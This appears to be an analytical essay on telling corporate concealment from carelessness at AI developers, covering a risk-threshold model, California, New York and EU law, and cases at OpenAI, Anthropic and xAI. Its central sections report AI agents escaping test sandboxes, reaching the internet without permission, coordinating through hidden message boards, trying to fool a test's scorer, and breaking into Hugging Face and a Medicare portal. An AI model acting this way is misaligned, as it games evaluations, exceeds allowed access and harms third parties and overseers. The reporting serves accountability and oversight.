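Someone who has to act before the facts are in can still ask which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that a developer knowingly did wrong. If an observer trusts the developer and is mistaken, the cost is *T*. If the observer takes precautions against a developer that did nothing of the kind, the cost is *S*. Trust therefore costs *pT* on average, and precautions cost (1 − *p*)*S*. Precautions are the cheaper choice when *pT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which rearranges to

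*p* > *S*/(*S* + *T*).

If misplaced trust does nine times as much harm as misplaced suspicion, so that *T* is 9 and *S* is 1, the threshold is 1/10. The observer should take precautions once the probability of knowing misconduct exceeds 10%, even if the developer is probably innocent. At a probability of 20%, for example, the expected harm is 1.8 units from trust and 0.8 from precautions.

"Never attribute to malice" sets a far higher threshold, because carelessness can remain an adequate explanation even when misconduct is much more likely. Someone who waits until misconduct is 90% likely before taking precautions acts as if misplaced suspicion were nine times as bad as misplaced trust, the reverse of the example.

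The razor's defenders can reply that it is a rule about what to believe of people and doesn't forbid precautions. An observer could attribute a missing test to carelessness and still insist on seeing the result. This is a good reply, but it means that the razor is no guide to whether a developer needs checking. A company therefore can't use the razor to justify asking for the benefit of the doubt when someone requests its test logs.

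The threshold also depends on the response, because some responses do more damage than others when they are mistaken. The figures below are invented, except for the prosecution ratio, which comes from the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

| Response | Cost of responding if there was no knowing misconduct (*S*) | Cost of not responding if there was (*T*) | Threshold |
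|---|---|---|---|
| Have an outside evaluator repeat the test | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Delay the release for a month | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Publicly accuse the developer of concealment | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Prosecute its executives | 10 | 1 | 91% |

*T* is lower for an accusation than for a repeated test because the test may already have protected the public. *S* is higher because a false accusation damages reputations and, as aviation's experience suggests, can discourage others from reporting mistakes. In the earlier example of a result missing from a safety report, the probability that the omission was deliberate rose from 20% to 43% and then 69% as further signs appeared. Given these values of *T* and *S*, an observer should ask for a repeat of the test when the probability is 20% and a delay when it reaches 43%, but should not accuse the developer of concealment even at 69%.

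The formula understates the case for precautions, since a repeated test also protects people from honest mistakes. Suppose 100 developers each leave out a test by accident, and in 20 cases the model has a dangerous ability that the test would have revealed. If each missed danger causes a loss of 9 units and each unnecessary test a loss of 1, trusting all the developers leads to a loss of 180 units and testing all the models to a loss of 80. Testing is the better policy even though every omission was accidental, so the observer doesn't need to estimate the probability of misconduct.

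All these results depend on estimates that people will dispute. A developer will say, perhaps rightly, that a month's delay costs more than its critics think. Precautions can also fail, and if a repeated test prevents only half of the harm from misplaced trust, the 10% threshold rises to about 18%. But a company and its critics can debate these estimates in public before anything goes wrong, and they can hardly do the same with an executive's private intentions.

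### What current law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mostly concerns conduct. In AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer can be penalized without proof of intent if it breaks its duties to publish, report or follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, and only the attorney general can sue.

State of mind matters more for false or misleading statements, but under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, good faith excuses a statement only if it was also reasonable. A spokesperson who sincerely but wrongly tells reporters that a test took place, without trying to check, could therefore put the company in breach, although someone applying Hanlon's razor would excuse the statement as an honest mistake. Legislators added the good-faith exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million,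 according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, though it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

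The same law does deal with motive when a company punishes a whistleblower. An employee who works on these risks only has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. Legislators shifted the burden of proof because employees can rarely prove why a company dismissed them.

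New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The act's ban on false statements has the same exception as California's, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, but its reporting deadline is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has happened, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but the 72 hours don't start until it learns the facts, so New York has only partly closed the gap in California's law.

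The amendment also removed the part of the act that came closest to a burden of proof. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation favoured the earlier version because it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that version with rules on transparency and reporting. Large developers will need to file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but it covers their owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of their models. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

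AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency rules are of limited use if nobody checks what companies publish. Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) reports that a New York state research centre will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it.

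Outsiders can sometimes check compliance themselves by seeing whether a developer has published a promised document. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Whether the accusation is correct doesn't depend on OpenAI's reasons. But such disputes may still depend on exactly what a company promised. When a watchdog made an earlier allegation about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

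The EU AI Act goes further than either state in making developers justify themselves. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer that disagrees must argue against the presumption. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. They can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, or else must show that they comply in another adequate way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent infringements. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove malice.

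American consumer-protection law is older and applies to every industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, without proving that anyone meant to mislead. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so a developer needs evidence before it advertises a model as thoroughly tested. State of mind does matter for financial penalties. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and it can seek penalties for breaking one of its rules only if the company knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful.

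The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, and in October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency can use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what happened, without first deciding whether anyone lied. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes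 to its models. The FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law when it made these demands.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on similar principles. It accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), and uses the state's unfair competition law. A court can order a company to stop misleading people under that law without finding that it did so on purpose, though the court can consider wilfulness when it sets the civil penalty.

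### Whether motive can wait

Critics of this approach object that motive helps to predict what a company will do next. A developer that lost a test result in a faulty database will probably stop losing results once it repairs the database, but one whose leaders hid the result may hide the next one more carefully. The right remedy also depends on motive. Careless staff may need training, a company whose leaders knowingly risked other people's safety may need new leaders, and deliberate deception of a regulator may call for prosecution. Ordering staff training will not stop executives from suppressing bad results.

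This is a good reason to investigate motive, but not to postpone everything else until the investigation ends. A regulator can order an independent test and the preservation of records within days, because both are useful whatever explains the developer's conduct. It can decide whether to seek new leadership or a prosecution after it has read the records. Rules about conduct can also make motive easier to establish. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can later see what it removed.

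A company's record also helps predict what it will do, whatever its motives. Car insurers charge a driver more after several accidents without finding out whether the driver was distracted, reckless or tired. A developer that has missed four of its last five reporting deadlines will probably miss another, and a regulator can reasonably watch it more closely on that basis alone.

The objection is harder to answer when a dishonest company can defeat the checks. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Regulators had judged the cars only by their conduct in the test, which the company had made misleading. An AI developer could similarly send an evaluator a safer version of a model than the one it sells. A careless developer might also send the wrong version, but it wouldn't choose the version most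 likely to pass. Evaluators can guard against both by testing the model through the public service without telling the developer which account they are using. They can do this without accusing anyone of cheating, but they have to design the test with the possibility of cheating in mind.

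## What OpenAI knew before its agents breached Hugging Face

California's complaint leaves open whether OpenAI ignored or missed the signs that its agents had escaped. Two reports on the incident, and some emails that reporters have seen, allow a better guess because they show roughly who at the company saw what, and when.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on sealed-off test environments to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the prototype did most of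 it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

### What staff saw

In a technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI reconstructed the events from its records. It worked out much of the agents' activity only afterwards, so the table separates what the agents did from what people at the company knew at the time.

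| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left each other notes on an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
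| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and repaired it; cyber testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware of the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
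| 19–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own role on 20 July; it told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

The responders to the alert on 27 June recognised that the agents had improvised a message board and were using the same service to move through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue.

Eight days later, when other signs revealed the takeover, the message board was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", in OpenAI's words. So some people at the company had known about the board for at least eight days, and perhaps for almost six weeks, without those leaders knowing. OpenAI does not say which team saw the activity in May or whom that team told.

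OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems, which was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, and that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery. The August report suggests a much longer delay, with almost eight weeks between the sighting in May and 20 July.

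OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Lacking hindsight is a fair excuse for misjudging what the signals meant, but a weaker one for not passing them on, since the responders had established the main facts on 27 June.

### The warnings to executives

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. The account appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters saw messages in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Workers whom the newspaper does not name, because they had no permission to speak, said that OpenAI added no security measures after the warnings.

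In the most damaging claim, which lies between these two, executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The account doesn't specify whether the reporters read this answer or heard about it from the workers. If they read it, it is good evidence of what the executives thought. A worker's memory of it could be accurate but would be easier to dispute. The article also states that the executives ignored the employees, although by its own account they replied but declined to act.

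The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) carries the same article with an AI-generated summary. In one line, the summary reports OpenAI's reply that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. As summarised, the reply describes the company's general attitude and does not address the emails.

OpenAI's more specific defence is that its protections fell behind its models' abilities. The technical report says the controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI's president made a similar admission, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The defence is plausible because the agents used software flaws that nobody had previously reported, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known one by a group of AI agents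 acting without authorisation.

But underestimating the models explains why the barriers failed better than it explains why nobody was watching. The employees had complained about monitoring, and a company that is unsure what its models can do has more reason to monitor them. OpenAI already had software that examines a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mainly applied it to models that its staff used for coding, and much less to research such as these tests. It estimates that the system it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because engineers who know how an attack unfolded can easily believe that they would have caught it, but OpenAI did have a suitable tool and was using it elsewhere.

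Other staff had been complaining about security for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that some employees raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A general complaint about security practices gave executives little notice that agents might attack another company. The long run of complaints may mean that executives were neglecting a known problem, or that they heard so many warnings that no single one stood out. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many such warnings the executives received, how many they acted on and how many proved unfounded, but the press mostly hears about the ones that came true.

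### Four explanations

Intent to harm is the easiest explanation to test. If OpenAI had wanted to hurt Hugging Face, there should be signs of a motive, and of an instruction to the agents or an attempt to keep the matter quiet. Nothing published so far shows any of these. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also attacked OpenAI and read 956 of its stored secrets. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it discovered the connection. It might not have been able to stay silent for long, since Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI planned to cause harm.

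The error was blameless only if nobody at OpenAI had a warning that a competent developer would have acted on. This fits the early weeks fairly well. An agent that leaves notes for other agents is odd, but research and security teams might each not realise that it concerned the other. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of incident.

The on-call staff in June also had some excuse. Most alerts are harmless, and staff cannot stop work for every one. This alert came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so suspicious activity may have looked normal. If staff had seen similar oddities before, they may also have grown used to them. But the agents were supposed to attack only the targets they had been given, and staff had found them moving through OpenAI's own network.

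It is very hard to argue that OpenAI was still blameless by 5 July. Responders had evidence that someone or something in the test environment had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI withdrew the agents' credentials that day. A competent developer would have asked whether the agents would try again by another route. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing two days later, but its response leaders did not know that the agents were cooperating. Agents reached the internet the next day.

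Carelessness would produce roughly this sequence, in which people see the signs without understanding them and the information never reaches anyone with the authority to act on it. It would also produce the half-measure of early July, when OpenAI repaired the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer, which an indifferent company might not have bothered to do, but the repair didn't address the agents' behaviour. The scale of what followed supports carelessness too. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a working monitor should have been able to flag the traffic without interpreting its content.

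OpenAI was reckless if someone with authority understood that the agents might harm outsiders and went ahead without good reason. Two decisions could qualify. The first is the executives' reply to the employees. If the Times is right, the executives knew that monitoring was thin and chose speed. But they could have known that without realizing that agents might break into another company. Whether they were reckless largely depends on what the employees' emails predicted. An email saying that a model might escape and attack someone would have been a much clearer warning than one saying that the logs were incomplete.

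The other decision was to restart the tests on 7 July. Whoever approved it may have known that agents had just taken over an internal system. If so, the danger was far more concrete than it had been in the emails. But the person may have sincerely believed that the repair had closed the hole, and there was a legitimate reason to continue, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Deadline pressure explains the restart less well than it first appears to, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype with no release date, though GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests.

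On the published evidence, OpenAI as a company was at least careless by early July. It is reasonable to suspect recklessness, but neither the technical report nor the Times account proves it. An observer who applied Hanlon's razor would conclude that OpenAI was careless without asking who approved the restart.

### Whether the same people had both warnings

The case for recklessness is strongest if one person saw both the employees' emails and the later alerts, because that person would have known that monitoring was poor and that agents were misbehaving. Nothing published shows that anyone saw both. The emails went to top executives, the alert of 27 June went to responders and on-call staff, and OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board.

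If that is accurate, the company's knowledge was divided among different people. The executives knew about the weak monitoring, the responders knew about the board, and the team from May knew that agents had reached the internet. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company would count as knowing all three, but a charge of recklessness requires that one person understood enough of the whole.

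Once someone has told OpenAI's executives that nobody is properly watching the tests, they can no longer treat a lack of bad news as a sign that the tests are going well. If they received that warning and didn't arrange to hear about trouble, they were partly responsible for their later ignorance. That alone would not be wilful blindness, since declining to slow a test because of a release date is different from wanting not to know.

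OpenAI's remedies suggest that it sees the gap between these groups as a main cause. Its new monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also defining who may stop a test. The pause rule would probably have required the responders on 27 June to pause the run, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. But it doesn't cover a warning emailed to an executive months in advance.

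### Incidents at other developers

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. METR mentions that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. Similar failures at several developers make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually incompetent. The developers may all have been ignorant of what their new models could do, or in too much of a hurry to find out.

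Organisations without a product to launch could help to distinguish commercial pressure from shared ignorance. If university laboratories and government testers had the same kind of accident with equally capable models, commercial pressure would be an unlikely cause. But if employees at Anthropic or Meta had also asked for closer monitoring and heard about release dates in reply, shared ignorance would no longer be believable, because people at each company would have seen the danger.

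Later incidents could also help show whether ignorance or pressure was the main cause. Since 21 July 2026, no developer can claim to be unaware that agents may break out of a test and attack third parties. If ignorance was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once developers have checked their test environments. If pressure was, they should continue, especially shortly before releases, and developers should adopt quick precautions sooner than time-consuming ones. A fair comparison would have to account for the models' growing abilities, which could lead to new incidents even at a careful company.

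Anthropic and Meta may have found their own incidents only because the news about OpenAI led them to search their records, in which case they had been ignorant as well. If either company knew earlier and kept quiet, OpenAI lost a chance to learn from that company's incident.

Pressure can also cause ignorance. A company in a hurry monitors its tests less, so it knows less about what its models are doing. Its executives can then truthfully say they didn't know, even though the hurry was the reason they didn't.

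### What the outside review covered

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, and their report, the most detailed account of it, is almost entirely about the agents. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, none of which concerned what OpenAI's staff knew. The questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they were doing, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

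OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May. Nearly everything the reviewers read came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the reviewers were not asked about the decision to let the run continue.

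Three reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. The records were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that not wanting to deter other developers from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement in drafting and redaction.

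*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The limits don't show that OpenAI was hiding something, since METR specialises in the behaviour of AI models, OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back to see more data, and METR praises OpenAI's openness. But the review doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of its own staff, because the reviewers did not see the technical report before publication and checking it was outside their remit.

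According to a footnote in METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear from the footnote whether the researchers knew this in May or pieced it together after the attack. If they knew in May, awareness of the problem was much wider than one team's sighting suggests, but if they learned it afterwards, their account adds little evidence of what OpenAI knew before the breach.

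### The records that would settle it

OpenAI's report says that on-call staff let the run continue, but not what they thought would happen if they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

OpenAI probably has records that would show what it knew. The team's messages from May would show whether it reported what it saw, and to whom. The notes on the June alert should list who received them and why the run continued. A reason such as "this is normal for a hacking test" would suggest carelessness, while "we can't lose a week" would suggest something worse. A log of similar alerts would help in judging the on-call staff fairly. Their advice was at least understandable if they had let 50 comparable runs continue without harm, but it is harder to excuse if nothing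 similar had happened before. The full exchange between the two employees and the executives would show what the employees predicted and how the executives answered.

Staff could fill in some of this from memory, but they may be reluctant. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one as METR's technical contact. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny being the source of a press leak and write that the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The dismissals don't prove that the company was hiding what it knew in July, but they make written records more valuable, because frightened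 staff may not tell everything they remember.

Investigators have the power to get these records. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, before California did, and Axios reports that other states had asked the company to preserve its documents. The approval to resume testing on 7 July is probably the most useful record to look for. If the person who gave it had read the notes from 27 June, they knew that agents were cooperating and moving through the network, and would need a good reason for going ahead. If the notes never reached that person, the restart was careless, and investigators would next need to find out why.

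## How concealment can be told from carelessness

Internal records would show what OpenAI's managers knew in July, but outsiders usually have to decide how far to trust a company before they see such records. They therefore rely on signs that are more common when a company is hiding something than when it has made a mistake.

### What to look for

The most important date is the day the company learned of the event. A company can't conceal what it hasn't noticed, so a delay before that day points to poor monitoring or, at worst, wilful blindness. Only a delay after that day can be concealment. Press reports usually measure the delay from the event itself, which can make slow discovery look like concealment.

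Silence is concealment only if the company owed somebody the information. Companies keep many things private without wronging anyone. A duty to disclose may come from a law, a contract or the company's own safety policy, and the victim of a break-in is owed an account of it even if no law requires one.

Telling some people about a problem and not others can also be a sign of concealment. Staff who forgot about the problem would tend to tell no one, whereas a company that briefs its investors but not its regulator has thought about who should know. There can be innocent reasons for this too. For example, an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see trade secrets that the public can't.

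It is hard for a company to bind people to silence by accident, because somebody has to draft the clause and collect the signatures. But lawyers reuse old templates, so a secrecy clause proves only that someone once chose secrecy. That may have been years ago, and the person may not be one of the company's current leaders.

A public statement that contradicts the company's records is probably false, but the speaker may have believed it. The contradiction is much stronger evidence of concealment if the speaker wrote or read those records than if they were in another department's files.

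A company that corrects an error before anyone else finds it deserves credit. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a probable example. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had not applied the filters to contractor chats for 11 months, and it downgraded its verdict from February. No outsider is known to have found the gap first. Leaving the filters off for that long looks careless, but Anthropic published the fact rather than concealing it. Failing to correct an error is weaker evidence of concealment, because a careless company may not have noticed the error.

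None of these signs is conclusive, so each should only shift the odds, as in the earlier example of the missing test result.

### OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" and that how OpenAI gave notice was also unacceptable, according to Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026).

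Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. The agent, which was assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

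OpenAI was unaware of the breach for at most the first 55 of the 84 days and knew about it for at least the last 29, because it had found out by 12 August. Someone may have noticed the breach before the team wrote it up, but nothing published shows that anyone did. On present evidence, the first 55 days were a failure of monitoring of the kind that also let agents attack Hugging Face.

The other 29 days are harder to explain. In its public statement, OpenAI said it had reviewed activity involving several Australian government departments and discovered that "our models took actions we did not intend", but it didn't explain the month that followed. OpenAI may have needed the time to work out what the agent had read, reproduce the flaw or take legal advice, and it was also notifying other affected parties. But others could still exploit the flaw during that time, and OpenAI had told Hugging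 Face about its role in that attack on the day it discovered it. The Hugging Face case was more urgent, though, because the attack was only days old.

OpenAI had also promised, in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), to report vulnerabilities it discovers in other organisations' software, including ones it comes across while using their systems. The policy is about vendors and open-source maintainers, so a government website doesn't fit it neatly. Still, a company with such a policy can't claim that it had never thought about telling people.

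The notice itself is ambiguous. OpenAI sent it at 2.42am Canberra time, but that was mid-morning in San Francisco, so the hour is less suspicious than it seems. OpenAI used an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days, but the government caused most of the further delay.

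A tip-off inbox is a normal place to report a bug, so OpenAI's security staff may have treated the matter as a bug in somebody else's server and overlooked that it was also an intrusion by their own company. Someone who hoped that nobody senior would read the email might have picked the same address. The email's contents favour the innocent explanation. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file, and it offered a briefing. The Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach themselves, and OpenAI could have reported the flaw without mentioning that its own model had exploited it.

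The evidence most awkward for OpenAI is its response to two members of Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that Ryan said it had refused to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complains that key questions from a letter of 10 August remain unanswered. OpenAI had a similar case on file by 12 August. The staff who handled the letter may not have known about it, and declining to answer is different from answering falsely. But OpenAI can't claim that nobody had asked.

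The messages between 12 August and 10 September would show whether anyone proposed telling Australia sooner and what reply they got. Without them, there is good evidence that OpenAI was slow, but fairly little that it was slow on purpose.

### Exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth a lot of money.

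Sam Altman responded within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that staff had been fixing the standard exit papers for about a month. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Days later Vox published more documents, including the 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, of a company that handled staff equity. The papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity. Other senior managers had signed letters telling departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the equity they had earned.

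The signature shows that Altman approved the powers, but not that he read them. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and it isn't clear whether "this" in his post referred to the clause or to how managers were using it. His denial could therefore be false, or true and embarrassing. To show that it was false, a critic would need an email or a meeting note in which someone explained the clause to him.

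The evidence against the company is much stronger and doesn't depend on what Altman knew. A clause that forbids people to mention the agreement has no purpose except secrecy. Somebody at OpenAI or its law firm wrote it, and managers repeatedly presented it to departing employees. Carelessness might explain why nobody senior questioned an old template, but it can't explain why the template contained that clause. Former staff are also among the few people who can tell outsiders about a developer's safety conduct, and employees who accept equity as part of their pay are entitled to know how they could lose it. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise after the story came out. If the company really had begun the repairs a month earlier, it deserves some credit for starting unprompted, although it had told the public nothing.

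Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, after OpenAI had abandoned its own, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said publicly that he knew of such agreements at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recently recognised that routinely using such clauses, even in narrow cases, conflicted with its mission, and that it was removing them. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

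Habryka called this last part a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee who had signed one, confirmed that his was very explicit, and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. Nanda's account is first-hand evidence against the word "unclear". It doesn't settle whether McCandlish knew the word was wrong, because McCandlish wrote of "some previous agreements" and may have had vaguer ones in mind. He could also have meant the first half of his sentence to grant a new permission, not to describe the old contracts. Publishing the standard agreements, with names removed, would resolve most of the dispute.

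Anthropic's practice was apparently narrower than OpenAI's. It arose in severance deals, and nobody has shown that Anthropic threatened to take back equity people had already earned. But the secrecy was just as deliberate, and Anthropic had about two months after the OpenAI story to disclose its own clauses before someone else did.

### Grok and the unauthorised changes

In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had hidden instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change, which co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made without asking anyone.

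On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

There was little delay in either case. xAI couldn't have hidden what Grok wrote, because millions of people could see it, but it could have hidden who made the changes and on whose orders. Suspicion fell on Musk in May because he had often spoken about the treatment of white South Africans, which gives him a possible motive, but no published record connects him to the change. xAI didn't name the person responsible. The word "unauthorised" doesn't rule out a very senior person, since any change that bypasses review is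 unauthorised in one sense.

Even if the explanation is true, it is an admission of poor controls. xAI knew from the February episode that one employee could rewrite the instructions of a widely used product, and in May somebody did it again. Ballantyne and Ditto's "cynical maxim" predicts this kind of trade, in which a company accepts a reputation for poor controls to avoid one for political manipulation. But an honest company with poor controls would give the same explanation.

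xAI did publish Grok's instructions, which counts in its favour because it gave outsiders something to check. In July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, reporters could see that the company had recently added a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised, and this time it didn't blame a rogue employee. It blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that had brought old instructions back into use. A company with a stock excuse would probably have reached for it again.

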